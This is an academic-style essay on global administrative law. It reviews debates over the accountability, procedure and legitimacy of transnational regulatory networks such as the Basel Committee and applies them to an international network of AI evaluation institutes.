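Keeping officials within their mandate is the least demanding aim. It takes an organisation's purpose for granted and requires only a check that each part is doing its job. Internal reporting and review against the organisation's own rules may be enough. Outsiders can help by reporting failures that those in charge would miss, and the Inspection Panel partly serves the Board in this way. But this aim does not require public comment on a new policy. In the Basel Committee's case, central bank governors could check whether the Committee had followed its charter,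 and bank depositors would need no role.

The second aim is to protect those whom a decision harms. It requires a hearing beforehand, specific reasons and independent review, whether a government or a global body makes the decision. The ombudsperson partly meets this requirement. This justification is strongest for decisions about identifiable people and weaker when a committee sets a capital standard that may slightly raise the cost of borrowing for millions. States can also have procedural rights, as *Shrimp-Turtle* shows. Rights can also favour those who are already strong. Kingsbury and colleagues note that foreign investors have used arbitration under investment treaties to challenge environmental regulation, and doubt that the public interest is always adequately represented in those proceedings.

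The democratic aim requires broad participation, published drafts and answers to the main comments, because it makes the public's views a reason to change a rule. It is also the hardest of the three aims to achieve globally. A national agency that obeys a statute carries out the decision of an elected legislature. No such legislature exists above the state, so the procedures would have to make up for its absence. There is also no agreement on who the relevant public is. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter has suggested that national institutions could hold the officials in networks to account. Kingsbury and colleagues consider this a partial solution and suspect that the way networks make decisions would limit it.

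The choice between these aims also depends on how much the participating states have in common. States with few shared values can still agree that an organisation should obey its own rules and respect its members' rights, but they may not agree on individual rights or what democracy requires. Kingsbury and colleagues therefore suggest that reformers might set democracy aside for now and work on the more limited aims. They leave open whether this is feasible or desirable.

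### Stewart's argument about disregard

Richard Stewart, who wrote the 2005 article with two co-authors, later proposed a different starting point. *Accountability and the Discontents of Globalization* (Stewart, 2006) had already compared two possible answers to global decisions that overlook important interests: American administrative law, which gives affected interests a right to be heard, and European deliberation among specialised bodies. In 2014 Stewart made the problem of overlooked interests, which he calls disregard, the centre of his theory.

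Disregard can be procedural, as when officials fail to find out how a decision will affect a group or ignore what the group tells them. It can also be substantive, when they unjustifiably harm a group because they have not properly considered its interests. Stewart believes that global regulators tend to disregard poorly organised groups and vulnerable individuals. Each body has a narrow mission and depends on the states and industries that support it, and no higher authority exists to correct the imbalance. One of his examples is the cholera that UN peacekeepers brought to Haiti. It killed about eight thousand people, and the UN refused to pay compensation.

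He finds the same bias in the overall pattern of regulation. The regimes that promote trade and investment are strong, while those that protect workers or the environment are often weak or nonexistent. Better procedures within existing bodies cannot fully solve this, so he also supports creating new bodies.

Stewart thinks only some of the people a decision affects have a claim to consideration, depending on the body's mission and the seriousness of the effect. Technical standards may matter little to anyone outside the group that uses them, whereas a dam can destroy a community. Where consideration is due, officials should at least gather information about the effects, weigh benefits against burdens and justify any harm under the rules they apply. These requirements usually leave more than one decision open. Stewart sets aside the disregard of weaker states as a separate problem, so his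 theory does not directly address the absence of most developing countries from the AI network, although it would apply to groups within those countries.

To find remedies, Stewart separates three kinds of measure that people often lump together as accountability.

| Kind of measure | What it includes | What it gives those who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | Membership, votes and other shares in decisions | Power over the decision itself |
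| Accountability mechanisms | Electoral, hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability | A right to demand an account and to impose a sanction or obtain another remedy |
| Other measures that promote responsiveness | Transparency, comments on drafts, reason-giving, competition in markets, competition between regulators, and reputation with peers or the public | A chance to influence the decision, without a right to a remedy |

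This definition is stricter than Grant and Keohane's, which counts market, peer and reputational pressure as forms of accountability. Stewart says the difference matters most to weak groups. A powerful state or bank can often get its way informally, but displaced villagers need to know whether they have a right to demand an answer or only a chance to send a letter. By this definition, consulting the public and publishing reasons makes a network more responsive but not more accountable.

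The distinction also explains why Stewart relies heavily on the third group of measures. Powerful members are reluctant to share votes, and it is often unclear who could speak for a large, unorganised group. Members and funders control most of the accountability mechanisms. Legal review is the most promising of these for outsiders, but powerful members often resist it as slow and costly, and access to courts is sporadic. Almost anyone can use publicity, comments and published reasons, though better-funded groups can use them more.

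Stewart then cautiously argues that these three procedures could count as administrative law even without a court or tribunal to enforce them, though he expects many domestic lawyers to find the idea heretical because courts have been central to their field. Global bodies depend on others to adopt their standards, and a regulator that examines how a standard was made before adopting it carries out an informal kind of review. This is perhaps the most useful part of his theory for networks, which have no tribunal, but it is also one of the more optimistic. A regulator may adopt a standard because markets or a powerful partner expect it to, whatever it thinks of the procedure.

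### Zaring's reply

In *Response to Richard Stewart, "Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance"*, David Zaring (2014), a scholar of financial regulation who sympathises with the project, asks how serious the problem is and what the alternative would be. His example is aircraft safety, where manufacturers, engineers and regulators from about a dozen countries largely settle the rules among themselves. Passengers and human rights groups have little interest in joining them as long as the rules produce good outcomes, and low participation in American consultations on aviation suggests the same. Even in domestic regulation, he points out, transparency often does little more than let the regulated industry comment.

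Zaring also observes that global bodies already follow many familiar principles of administrative law. He welcomes more scrutiny but fears that elaborate procedures for people who do not want them could make a working form of cooperation rigid. He thinks the case for reform is simpler in the United States, where a statute guarantees public participation and an international deal can undermine it.

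Zaring's reply is persuasive where everyone wants roughly the same thing and failures are easy to see, as in aviation safety. It is less persuasive for bank capital, because shareholders, borrowers and taxpayers can have different interests, and a weak standard may look fine until a crisis. Low participation may mean that people trust the regulator or that they lack the resources to follow its work. Stewart accepts that procedures take time and money and that some technical bodies may not need all of them. The two differ mainly over who should bear the burden of proof. Stewart presumes that public bodies owe consideration to those they seriously affect, while Zaring wants evidence of harm before reformers impose procedures on a working body.

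### Why call it law?

Most global bodies adopt these procedures voluntarily and can often depart from them without penalty, so their status as law is open to question. The traditional sources of international law offer limited support for that status, because custom comes mainly from the conduct of states and general principles require wide agreement among legal systems. In 2005, Kingsbury and colleagues suggested reviving the Roman idea of *ius gentium*, a law common to peoples, to include norms that develop among many kinds of institution. They admitted that it was uncertain whose practice would count and how much would be needed.

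Benedict Kingsbury offered a fuller answer in *The Concept of "Law" in Global Administrative Law* (2009). He began with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that law depends on social facts, above all the criteria by which officials recognise a rule as valid. He added a requirement of "publicness", meaning that a norm counts as law only if it claims to come from the whole society and to deal with matters that concern the society as such. Publicness requires more than publicity, since a committee could publish all its papers and still serve only its members. But the two are closely connected, because people have little basis for accepting a rule as their own if they cannot find out who made it or why.

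If Kingsbury is right, a body that wants others to treat its norms as law must act openly and give reasons. The argument has less force against a body that disclaims any legal authority, as the Basel Committee does. Such a body can say that it offers only advice, and reformers then have to show that people treat the advice as binding.

### How Kingsbury revised the project

Kingsbury (2020), in *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*, takes a more guarded view of the field. He associates its rise with the years from about 1990 to 2015, when international institutions multiplied and North Atlantic governments dominated many of them. Since then, politicians in many countries have turned against "global governance". The United States has obstructed appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, the tribunal that decided *Shrimp-Turtle*. NGOs have also become more sceptical. During negotiations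 on a trade agreement between the EU and the United States, some criticised the provisions on public participation as a licence for business to lobby.

Kingsbury still sees uses for all four procedures, but he now stresses that a body may not need them and that they can be counterproductive. Whether they help depends largely on the problem the body is trying to solve. In a coordination problem, everyone gains from doing the same thing, as when firms agree on the size of a plug. Formal participation and review may add little if the choice affects outsiders only slightly and does not strongly favour some firms over others. In a cooperation problem, each party is tempted to let the others bear the burden. Solutions usually create winners and losers, so the case for procedures is stronger. It is also stronger when a programme can seriously harm individuals.

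The case for procedure in the AI network depends on how its evaluations are used. If institutes only want comparable measurements, they have a coordination problem, and an elaborate procedure might slow them down for little benefit. But the network expects evaluations to help governments and businesses decide whether to adopt AI. The choice of test could then affect which developers win customers, and a weak test could expose the public to undetected risks. Kingsbury gives effects like these as reasons for procedure.

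He also observes that scholars of global administrative law have made limited progress with documents and tools that influence conduct without looking like regulation, such as recommended best practices, rankings, models and algorithms. The AI network's main products are a best practice document and methods for scoring AI models, so they belong to this category.

### Proposals for AI

Kingsbury's chapter predates the first AI institutes. It discusses AI as one of several technologies that may change what transparency, reason-giving and review mean, and notes that Facebook and other companies had created substitute terms similar to those of global administrative law. It does not propose a regime for AI.

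José Ignacio Hernández, a professor of administrative law, argues for global administrative procedures in *A Global Administrative Law for an Era of AI*, published in The Regulatory Review. He builds on a proposal by Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel for an international AI agency and sets out three steps. Scholars and policymakers would first compare national legal systems and identify common principles, such as due process, proportionality and a duty to give reasons. Governments and civil society would then cooperate through networks and non-binding instruments. Finally, governments would create a global agency with powers to make rules and decide cases. He considers the last step the hardest but thinks it could be necessary, because recommendations depend on each country's capacity to implement them, and some governments in the Global South have little capacity.

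The proposal mainly describes an institution that does not exist. Hernández does not mention the AI institutes or their network, although their joint work on soft law resembles his second step. He treats that step as a transition and does not say how a network should consult people, explain its guidance or deal with complaints in the meantime. Nor does he explain why governments that prefer an informal network would give an agency binding powers.

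Stewart's version of administrative law, which has no tribunal, would be easier to apply. The AI network's members could publish draft guidance, invite comments and say which ones they had rejected, without a treaty or new legal powers. They would still need to publish a mandate before anyone could judge whether the guidance was within it.

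## The case that existing checks are enough

Defenders of regulatory networks argue that participating officials are already accountable to their national agencies, which usually answer to a minister or legislature. An agency that sends an official to a meeting in Basel, for example, expects a report afterwards. Defenders therefore think new global procedures would partly duplicate domestic checks and could reduce the informality that makes networks useful. None of the main defenders thinks the existing checks work perfectly. They disagree with reformers mainly about where to strengthen those checks and how much formality networks can adopt and still work well.

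### Slaughter's theory of networks

Slaughter (2004) argued in *A New World Order* that states increasingly act through their regulators, judges and legislators, who deal directly with their counterparts abroad instead of going through a foreign ministry. These officials exchange information, train staff from weaker agencies and help one another enforce the law, and some try to harmonise national rules. In the process they absorb common professional norms and gain a reputation among their peers that they want to keep.

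Slaughter preferred networks of national officials to two alternatives. She thought national governments would never cede their power to a world government, and that handing global problems to international organisations, companies and NGOs would let people whom no electorate could remove make public policy. In a network, national officials still make the decisions, and she wanted them to be the accountable core of a wider circle of businesses and campaigners.

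Critics replied that networks let like-minded experts escape politics and mistake political choices for technical ones. Slaughter answered that many countries deliberately insulate their central bankers from politics, and asked why those bankers should face tighter control when they coordinate abroad than when they act at home. She also doubted that the networks were a cabal, because the Basel Committee had tried and failed to agree on similar regulations after the 1988 capital agreement, as had the securities regulators in IOSCO.

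Neither answer is conclusive. Barr and Miller observe that central bankers' independence raises concerns about accountability when they also regulate banks. The evidence of failure soon became outdated, because the Basel Committee completed Basel II in the year Slaughter's book appeared. She had anticipated this possibility, writing that fears of unchecked technocrats could become more justified if networks made rules that their members could enforce without any other political input.

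She was also wary of the usual remedies. Publishing the minutes of countless meetings may overwhelm citizens while helping well-organised industries press their case. She took seriously the legal scholar Martin Shapiro's warning that open participation favours "experts and enthusiasts", who have the strongest motive to take part but do not represent the wider public. A fairly neutral official may weigh competing interests better than they do.

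Her own proposals therefore rely heavily on national institutions:

- Governments should treat work with foreign counterparts as part of an official's ordinary job and hold the official responsible for it.
- Networks should put their activities on public websites with links to the national agencies involved.
- Legislators should form networks of their own, partly to oversee the regulators.
- Companies and NGOs should be able to monitor and advise a network, but identifiable officials should make the decisions.
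- Each country should choose its own further controls. In the United States, Congress could require agencies to report every foreign contact, its purpose and its result, and might even provide for judicial review.

She also proposed informal norms for how members deal with one another. A network should have clear criteria for membership, admit any government institution that meets them, and give every member an equal chance to shape the agenda. Members should presume that a foreign rule is a legitimate difference rather than a mistake, and consult counterparts whose interests their actions affect. Power should be subject to checks and balances, and decisions should be made as close to citizens as possible. The AI network appears to have no published criteria for admission, so it would do poorly on the first norm.

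Slaughter argues that officials already answer to the right people, who need better means of supervising them. It is less clear what outsiders would gain. She says officials with both domestic and international duties still have only one audience, at home. Yet she also expects them to serve a global interest, and sometimes to accept tighter restrictions than their own constituents want. Foreigners who think an official has neglected that interest could not use a vote to punish the official.

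### Two layers of procedure at Basel

Barr and Miller tested the case for networks on the Basel Committee, a club of central bankers that met in private and looked like the worst example. They thought international cooperation on bank regulation was necessary because bank failures spread across borders and countries may compete by weakening their standards. They defended the way the Committee had come to work, but not the content of Basel II.

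The Committee negotiated the 1988 agreement in closed meetings, and the public first saw the rule when it was finished. The United States and the European Union then adopted it with little further procedure. For Basel II, the Committee published a first consultation paper in June 1999 and the final text five years later. In between, it issued two more full drafts and several background papers, held workshops with banks, and posted the comments on its website, where anyone could compare them with the next draft. It also ran four studies of how the proposals would change banks' capital, using data from more than 350 banks in over 40 countries.

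During those years, the Committee dropped from its drafts a proposed floor on the capital that banks must hold against operational risk, meaning losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems. It also lowered the requirement for loans to small businesses. Barr and Miller admit that they cannot tell how much outside comments caused such changes and how much the regulators' own discussions did. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had publicly opposed the draft, and his opposition may have influenced the change for small businesses more than any comment letter did.

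Some supervisors from countries without a seat on the Committee also took part in its work. They joined the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in a liaison group that the Committee formed, and the group helped develop a simpler version of the capital rules for less sophisticated banks.

National rule-making provided the second layer. In 2003, the American agencies asked for comments on how to implement the draft and what position to take in the remaining negotiations. More than 25 community organisations replied, whereas only one community group had written to the Basel Committee about its 2001 draft. The agencies also disagreed in public, which showed outsiders what was in dispute. The Comptroller of the Currency attacked the draft's complexity, while the Federal Reserve largely supported the draft.

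Domestic decisions changed whether and how the standard was applied. American regulators planned to require only about ten of the largest banking organisations to use the new approach and expected about ten more to choose it. They postponed it when the fourth study showed that capital at American banks could fall much further than they had believed. In Europe, the Commission consulted twice and published a detailed response to comments on its draft directive. A committee of the European Parliament proposed 887 amendments before Parliament approved the directive. China and India decided not to apply the new capital rules to their banks.

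Barr and Miller argue mainly that the two layers strengthen each other. The Committee's published papers gave people the information they needed to comment at home and helped legislators check what their negotiators were doing. Negotiators learned from national consultations what their own publics would resist, and the Committee acknowledged that it would have to consider the results before finalising the accord. Someone who examined only the meetings in Basel, or only the American regulations, would underestimate how many chances people had to object. Barr and Miller thought the record contradicted Zaring's argument that the domestic stage came too late to matter.

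Barr and Miller go further for countries with weak institutions, arguing that an international network can make their governments more answerable to citizens. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, reformers in South Korea used the Basel principles, with pressure from the IMF, to overcome domestic interests that had blocked more transparent banking. Barr and Miller still advise caution about justifying outside pressure in the name of democracy.

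Basel II was a favourable case for this argument. Negotiations lasted for years, banks had the money and the motive to comment, and the United States had several bank regulators that could argue with one another, while most countries have one. The second layer also requires a national agency that has a real choice about adopting the rules. Barr and Miller accept that when the IMF and the World Bank make adoption a condition of loans, the case for light procedure weakens and developing countries could rightly demand a place on the Committee. Even for other countries, they wanted more transparency and wider participation than Basel II had offered.

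They cautioned that an informal body may need more oversight than a formal one, because informal talks are harder to observe, easier for large banks to capture and likely to consider a narrower range of values. They also noted that a non-binding standard might seem to need fewer safeguards than a domestic regulation, because a national agency will examine it again.

The other caution is that if the law attaches demanding procedures to international negotiations, officials may move their discussions to a still less formal setting. The public could then end up with less participation and review than it had before. Barr and Miller offer no formula for balancing these risks, but they advise designing the international procedure so that it makes the domestic one more meaningful. This arguably favours duties that are easy for officials to meet, such as publishing a draft, over formal hearings that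 they would have good reason to avoid.

### Informal does not have to mean unaccountable

A broader defence came from a research project on informal international lawmaking, with more than 40 scholars and 30 case studies in fields from finance to medicines and the internet. In *When Structures Become Shackles*, Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) used the project's findings to question the habit of treating treaties as the standard that networks fail to meet.

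Governments made fewer new multilateral treaties after the 1990s. They deposited about 35 with the UN Secretary-General in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 in the following decade and none between 2011 and 2013. For many problems, then, the realistic alternative to an informal agreement may be no agreement.

Their second point was that treaties guarantee less than people assume. International law requires only that the states consent. Two unelected leaders can make a valid treaty in five minutes in a back room, without consulting anyone. Pauwelyn and colleagues call this "thin state consent" and contrast it with the "thick stakeholder consensus" they found in some informal bodies. In those bodies, a standard needs general agreement after a process that considers all the interests concerned and tries to reconcile them, but no single participant can veto the result. Informal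 rules are also easier to correct. The Financial Action Task Force had revised its money-laundering recommendations three times since 1990, while amending a treaty often requires unanimity and a new ratification.

One example is the Internet Governance Forum, where government, business, civil society and the technical and academic communities each supplied between 21% and 24% of participants in 2010. This balance is impressive, but it was probably easier to achieve because the forum adopts no binding decisions.

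*The Exercise of Public Authority through Informal International Lawmaking* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2011), an earlier paper from the project, describes how accountability can work inside a network that has no formal procedure. A superior has authorised each official to attend and has probably given instructions. That superior answers to another, and in a democracy the chain ends with a parliament or an elected leader. Some agencies also apply their domestic procedures to their international work. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration uses notice and comment when it forms its position on standards from the ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies harmonise the requirements for approving medicines.

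However, this chain makes officials accountable to those who sent them, not to people in other countries who live with the result. Pauwelyn and colleagues regard this as probably the most serious accountability problem of informal lawmaking. Their starkest example is the ICH, where regulators from the United States, the EU and Japan worked with the drug industry on guidance that allowed companies to give some patients in clinical trials a placebo instead of a proven treatment. Companies often ran such trials in developing countries, and patients died whom existing treatments could have saved. Pauwelyn and colleagues think this might not have happened if those countries had helped write the guidance. The ICH did reform in 2012, ending the industry's veto and agreeing to publish more technical documents.

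The project therefore supports a narrower claim than "existing checks are enough", namely that informality does not by itself make a body unaccountable and that a network can outperform a treaty organisation. But Pauwelyn and colleagues would base the level of accountability on a norm's subject and effects, whether or not it is legally binding. They also want national agencies to be transparent, give reasons and invite comments in their international work as they do at home. Many agencies do not yet do this internationally.

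### Applying the case to AI

The AI network seems suited to light procedural requirements. Its members compare ways of measuring models without setting a score that any model must reach, and governments can ignore their advice. Pauwelyn and colleagues hold that a body needs to be accountable only when it exercises public authority, by determining what others may do or reducing their freedom. Slaughter likewise thought that fears about bypassing democratic rule-making hardly applied to networks that only exchange information. On either view, 20 pages of voluntary advice on testing give much less reason for concern about accountability than a bank capital standard does.

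Speed is another argument. Basel II took five years to negotiate, and many AI tests would be useless after that long. Many models had already mastered even the benchmarks in the network's 2024 pilot. Pauwelyn and colleagues found that regulators in scientific fields often avoid binding rules because the science may change before they finish writing them. The AI network turned its points of consensus into fuller guidance in five months, which a treaty body would have struggled to match.

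The case for a small group draws on a wider argument about AI governance. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) opposed early efforts to centralise it, including calls by the UN Secretary-General and the leaders of OpenAI for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They thought that no single institution could keep up with a technology that its own developers did not fully understand. They preferred many overlapping efforts, including the network of AI institutes, so that one could fail without bringing down the rest and governments could learn which worked. They also expected the deepest cooperation among countries with similar economic and security interests, and less common ground in a wider forum that had to satisfy both the United States and China.

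This is a good argument against waiting for a global agency. It has less bearing on how each network should treat outsiders, and Kerry and colleagues do not use it to defend closed networks. They want to involve as many stakeholders as an effective outcome requires, and to give poorer countries more access to the bodies that set AI standards. Their main precedent is the internet, which has no central governing body. But this informal model acquired more explicit accountability when the US government decided to give up its connection with ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names. The new arrangements made ICANN's board accountable to the internet's stakeholders. Kerry and colleagues add that AI raises much broader questions of public policy than domain names do.

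Barr and Miller's argument also applies less well to the AI network than to Basel. A Basel standard normally applies to a bank only after a national agency has written a rule, which gives the public a second chance to object. The AI network addresses its guidance to third-party evaluators, who can follow it as soon as it appears. No agency has to act first, so there may be no domestic consultation. The closest equivalent is the earlier consultation on the US draft guide, which covered only one member's contribution.

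The network also cannot yet claim a thick consensus, since outsiders had no evident chance to comment on a draft. The need for speed would justify a shorter consultation than Basel's, but it does not obviously justify having none. NIST found time to consult on its guide, although the network still had to cite it in draft form in July. Barr and Miller's warning about driving officials into more informal settings also deserves some weight. The AI network has no public charter to abandon, but its better-equipped members could do much of their joint testing bilaterally, and Kenya would probably lose more from that than Britain would.

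### Is measurement merely technical?

Much of the defence depends on the idea that measurement is a matter for experts, and some measurement clearly is. For example, public comments would have added little when Singapore and the United States worked out why their mathematics scores differed in the 2024 pilot.

Choosing what to measure is different. Barr and Miller concede the equivalent point for banking, saying it would be a mistake to see the Committee's work as "value-neutral, expert, technocratic decision-making". The capital charge on a small-business loan affects who can borrow and at what price, even though it looks like an estimate of risk, which is why a chancellor took an interest in it. Experts can estimate how often such loans fail, but they have no special authority to decide how much credit a society should give up for safer banks.

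AI evaluators face similar choices. With a limited budget, they may have to choose between testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks and testing whether its safeguards are weak in Kiswahili. They must also decide whether to report a model's best performance or its ordinary one. Safeguards tend to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, so an evaluator that tests only in English may overstate how safe a model is for many of its users. Members may have had sound practical reasons for leaving multilingual testing and propensity evaluations out of the best practice document, but these omissions still affect which harms an evaluator is likely to find.

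Slaughter saw this difficulty even in advice without formal authority. She wrote that the technical consensus in a code of best practice may be worrying because consumers, workers and businesses have probably never challenged the people who wrote it. If a network of legislators issued a rival code on the same subject, she expected it to differ over which practice was best and whose interests that practice served.

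A defender can argue that the AI network leaves the most important choice to others. Under its guidance, evaluators first decide why they are testing and what they want to know, so they, or the government or company that commissioned the test, make the value judgement. This fits Slaughter's principle that decisions should stay close to citizens, and it is a better defence than claiming that measurement is value-free.

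The reply is less convincing for the newcomers the document is meant to help. The network expects them to begin with existing automated tests, which cover what earlier researchers found interesting or easy to score, so an inexperienced evaluator may never deliberately choose which harms matter. The network's members therefore have a reason to explain their choice of subjects and to let outsiders dispute it before the guidance is final. Not every change to a scoring method needs a public consultation, and corrections such as the one between Singapore and the United States can be left to the people who can read the logs.

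## The case that procedure legitimises power without restraining it

A third group of scholars thinks reformers and defenders both expect too much of procedure. A committee can publish its drafts and answer every comment while its most powerful members still get what they wanted. If outsiders then accept the result more readily, the procedure has strengthened the committee without restraining it. Some of these scholars want to change the rules that global bodies apply, some want legislatures to decide, and some prefer rival authorities to a single orderly system. Others mainly object to calling any of this law.

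### Chimni on co-option and resistance

The Indian legal scholar B. S. Chimni made this argument from the perspective of developing countries in *Co-option and Resistance* (2005). Kingsbury and colleagues had confined global administrative law to procedure and left aside the content of the rules, but Chimni argues that the two cannot be separated. He believes that a transnational capitalist class shapes international institutions to suit itself. Better procedure leaves their unjust rules in place and may create a false impression that the institutions now respond to poor countries. Large corporations also have more resources than most to use the procedure.

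Reformers praise the *Shrimp-Turtle* ruling because it gave foreign exporters a right to be heard, but Chimni stresses that it also accepted a unilateral trade ban for environmental purposes, a radical departure from the earlier *Tuna-Dolphin* cases. The importing country had to negotiate first, but it did not have to reach an agreement. According to the legal scholar Gregory Shaffer, whom Chimni quotes, the US State Department then revised its procedures but still required shrimpers in developing countries to use the American device for letting turtles escape. People who care more about turtles than about trade may welcome that outcome, but it still supports Chimni's point that a hearing need not change a decision.

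His main test of participation is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food-standards body. Its standards are not legally binding, but a country that departs from them is more likely to face a dispute at the WTO. Many developing countries could not afford to send delegates, few held leading positions, and some chairs declared a consensus when there plainly was none. A trust fund that opened in 2004 soon paid for delegates from 37 countries, about a fifth of which had never taken part before.

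The fund did not solve the problem of paying to meet the standards. Chimni cites an estimate that training Sri Lanka's 70,000 spice traders to meet them would cost about $1.95 million, when the government had $24,000 for it. Members also found it hard to reopen an agreed standard, so newcomers had little chance of changing those already hurting them. Under WTO law, a country could also apply stricter rules than Codex's if it could justify them scientifically. An exporter could therefore get the standard it wanted at Codex and still face stricter rules in a rich market.

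Chimni is more hopeful about procedure at the UN refugee agency, which received about 66,000 individual refugee claims in 2001. NGOs complained that the agency used secret evidence, did not give reasons for rejections and offered no independent appeal. In September 2005 it published procedural standards that recognised the need to give reasons and the importance of legal aid, though NGOs saw too little progress on secret evidence and appeals. Chimni thinks procedure can achieve more here because refugee law already has human rights content that critics can invoke against the agency, and because NGOs kept up the pressure.

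He draws a similar lesson from India, where courts can review officials but most poor people cannot realistically reach a court. In 2005 residents' groups in Delhi forced the city government to withdraw a 10% rise in electricity charges. In a village in Rajasthan, people mobilised in 2001 after seeing the local council's spending on public works painted on a wall. They were able to expose fraud worth about seven million rupees because an organised movement was ready to use the published information.

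Chimni therefore welcomes global administrative law only as a "very limited tool of resistance and change". He argues that even this limited role depends on seven conditions, including money and technical help for developing countries and NGOs, a global convention on the right to information, and substantive rules with a strong human rights dimension.

Kingsbury concedes much of this. He writes that whether the procedures are window dressing depends partly on case-by-case struggles, and that progressive campaigners have used them well in some regimes and failed in many others. As an example of co-option, he cites pharmaceutical companies, which successfully pushed for extensive administrative procedures in the WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property to protect their products and constrain governments.

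But he also records support from the developing world. Trevor Manuel, then South Africa's finance minister, told a conference in 2008 that global administrative law was an idea whose time had come. Manuel had represented the country at the IMF, the World Bank and the Financial Action Task Force, and had found their decision-making poor. In later work, which Kingsbury cites, Chimni calls the field a partial approach to international law but includes adherence to it among the reforms that international institutions need. His complaint there is that procedure is insufficient, which is easier to reconcile with the reformers' case than a claim that procedure does harm. Chimni's objection about content still holds, because a right to comment on a draft gives nobody a say over which subjects the body takes up or which rules lie behind the draft.

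### Are the principles Western?

In *The Quest for Principles and Values* (2006), the British administrative lawyer Carol Harlow considered four possible sources of principles for a global system: the procedural principles of national administrative law, the rule-of-law values that supporters of free trade promote, the "good governance" values of the World Bank and the IMF, and human rights. She concluded that a universal set of principles was hard to identify and not especially desirable.

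Harlow objects to a global administrative law for two reasons. She argues that administrative law is mainly a Western construct that protects Western interests and could harm developing economies, and that courts and tribunals were developing much of the global version, which turned political questions into legal ones. Chimni wants fuller participation and fairer rules, whereas Harlow would rather let different legal systems develop separately. Sujith Xavier adds that settlers in North America used domestic administrative law to further colonisation, and argues that scholars therefore should not assume a global version will benefit the Global South.

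Kingsbury partly answers this by describing the field as a patchwork that differs from one regime to the next, which leaves room for the diversity Harlow wants. The villagers in Rajasthan also showed that a principle's origin does not determine who can use it. Yet Kingsbury accepts that NGOs from Europe and North America spread these procedures partly because the same methods had worked for them at home, and that critics in developing countries have long called the promise of participation illusory.

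Governments of developing countries have a further reason for caution, because opening consultation to anyone, as reformers usually want, might reduce the relative influence of these governments, which reformers hope to help. *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (Daugirdas, 2026) finds that they have consistently been warier than richer governments of admitting private actors. In the early 2000s they complained that some NGOs, especially Northern ones, had a stronger voice at the IMF and the World Bank than many small countries did. They also led the effort at the World Health Organization to regulate dealings with companies, foundations and NGOs. By then the Gates Foundation had become the WHO's second-largest contributor and earmarked nearly all of its money for projects it chose. Governments of developing countries may care more about being members of the bodies that make decisions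 than about having the right to submit comments.

### Procedure without a legislature

A national agency that consults the public is normally filling in the details of a statute. No such statute exists above the state, so the public can comment on how a transnational body uses its power but has never agreed that the body should have it. On this view, procedure supplements democratic authorisation but cannot replace it.

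Critics on both the left and the right share the objection. Some on the left fear that experts and business will settle questions that belong to politics. On the right, the American "new sovereigntists" insist that international commitments should pass through the country's own constitutional procedures, such as a Senate vote on a treaty. Networks heighten both concerns because their agreements are not treaties. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals up to about 2023, notes that American policy has been shifting towards non-binding agreements, and treats this as a reason for modest expectations of new treaty bodies.

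The legal scholar Ming-Sung Kuo has developed this objection in the most detail. *The Concept of 'Law' in Global Administrative Law* (Kuo 2009), a reply to Kingsbury's article of the same name, observes that treaty ratification gives the public only flimsy control over the creation of global bodies. Informal networks are created without even this control. Once a body is running, its decisions attract little public argument, and only people with privileged access to information can act as informed citizens. Kuo concludes that scholars are tacitly privatising legitimacy, and opens a longer article, *Taming Governance with Legality?* (2011), under the heading "Legitimacy Privatized".

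The legal theorist Karl-Heinz Ladeur gave a mixed response in *"Constitutionalizing" Global Administrative Law or Experimenting with a Hybrid Transnational Legal Order* (2011). He thought that lawyers could transfer concepts from the Western state to global law, though with difficulty. Kuo replied the same day that domestic agencies learn from the public within a structure that also contains a legislature and courts, whereas in global regulation law-making and administration merge, courts hardly matter, and it is unclear where the public should take part.

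Defenders can concede that consultation is not equivalent to an election. Liam Murphy, a legal philosopher whom Kingsbury quotes, doubts that the procedures amount to law but thinks they would obviously be a good thing where stronger democratic accountability is missing. Kingsbury adds that they do not seem to displace any more promising strategy. A critic could respond that legislators may feel less need to intervene once a body has consulted the public. Basel II is evidence against this, because the Basel Committee's consultation papers made legislative oversight easier.

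The gap in authorisation remains, however. There is no sign that any legislature voted on the AI network's mission statement. If the members invited comments on their next document, they would learn what readers thought of its advice on testing, but not whether voters wanted these agencies to decide what counts as good testing.

### Which public?

Krisch (2006), who co-wrote the field's founding article, argues in *The Pluralism of Global Administrative Law* that nobody has settled to whom global bodies should be accountable. Three constituencies compete for primacy. The national constituency consists of publics that want a global body to respect their own laws and elections. The international one consists of states, which want it to respect what they have jointly agreed. The cosmopolitan one consists of individuals everywhere, whatever their governments think. A procedure that serves one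 constituency may offend another.

The dispute over terrorism sanctions illustrates the problem. The Security Council acted for the community of states, while the European court in *Kadi* protected individuals under EU law. If the Council had obeyed the court, one region's judges would have overruled a decision made on behalf of the whole UN. Instead, the Council created an ombudsperson but kept the final decision, and neither side had to accept the other's supremacy.

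Krisch expects such untidy accommodation to last and prefers it to the alternatives. In his view, a federal division of powers would cause friction over who has the highest authority, and a system of power-sharing between the constituencies would be hard to operate. Refusing to rank the constituencies also acknowledges that each has weak claims to speak for everyone, and respects people's disagreement about which political community should decide. In *The Case for Pluralism in Postnational Law*, he admits that pluralism has its own difficulties and is not necessarily better on every count, but thinks it suits people's divided allegiances. Shaffer (2012), in *A Transnational Take on Krisch's Pluralist Postnational Law*, describes the position as a break with the idea of a global constitution with common values and clear lines of authority.

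Kingsbury would manage the competition by treating each body that exercises public power as a separate jurisdiction and ordering relations between them as courts do when a case involves the laws of several countries. Under Stewart's theory of disregard, only people whom a decision seriously affects have a claim to consideration, which reduces the number of competing claims. Neither theory provides a way to decide who should prevail when two seriously affected groups want opposite things.

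But pluralism also disadvantages some people. A regulatory body has to accommodate those who can block its decisions, such as a European court or a large market. People without such a court or market may have no authority to turn to, even when several authorities compete.

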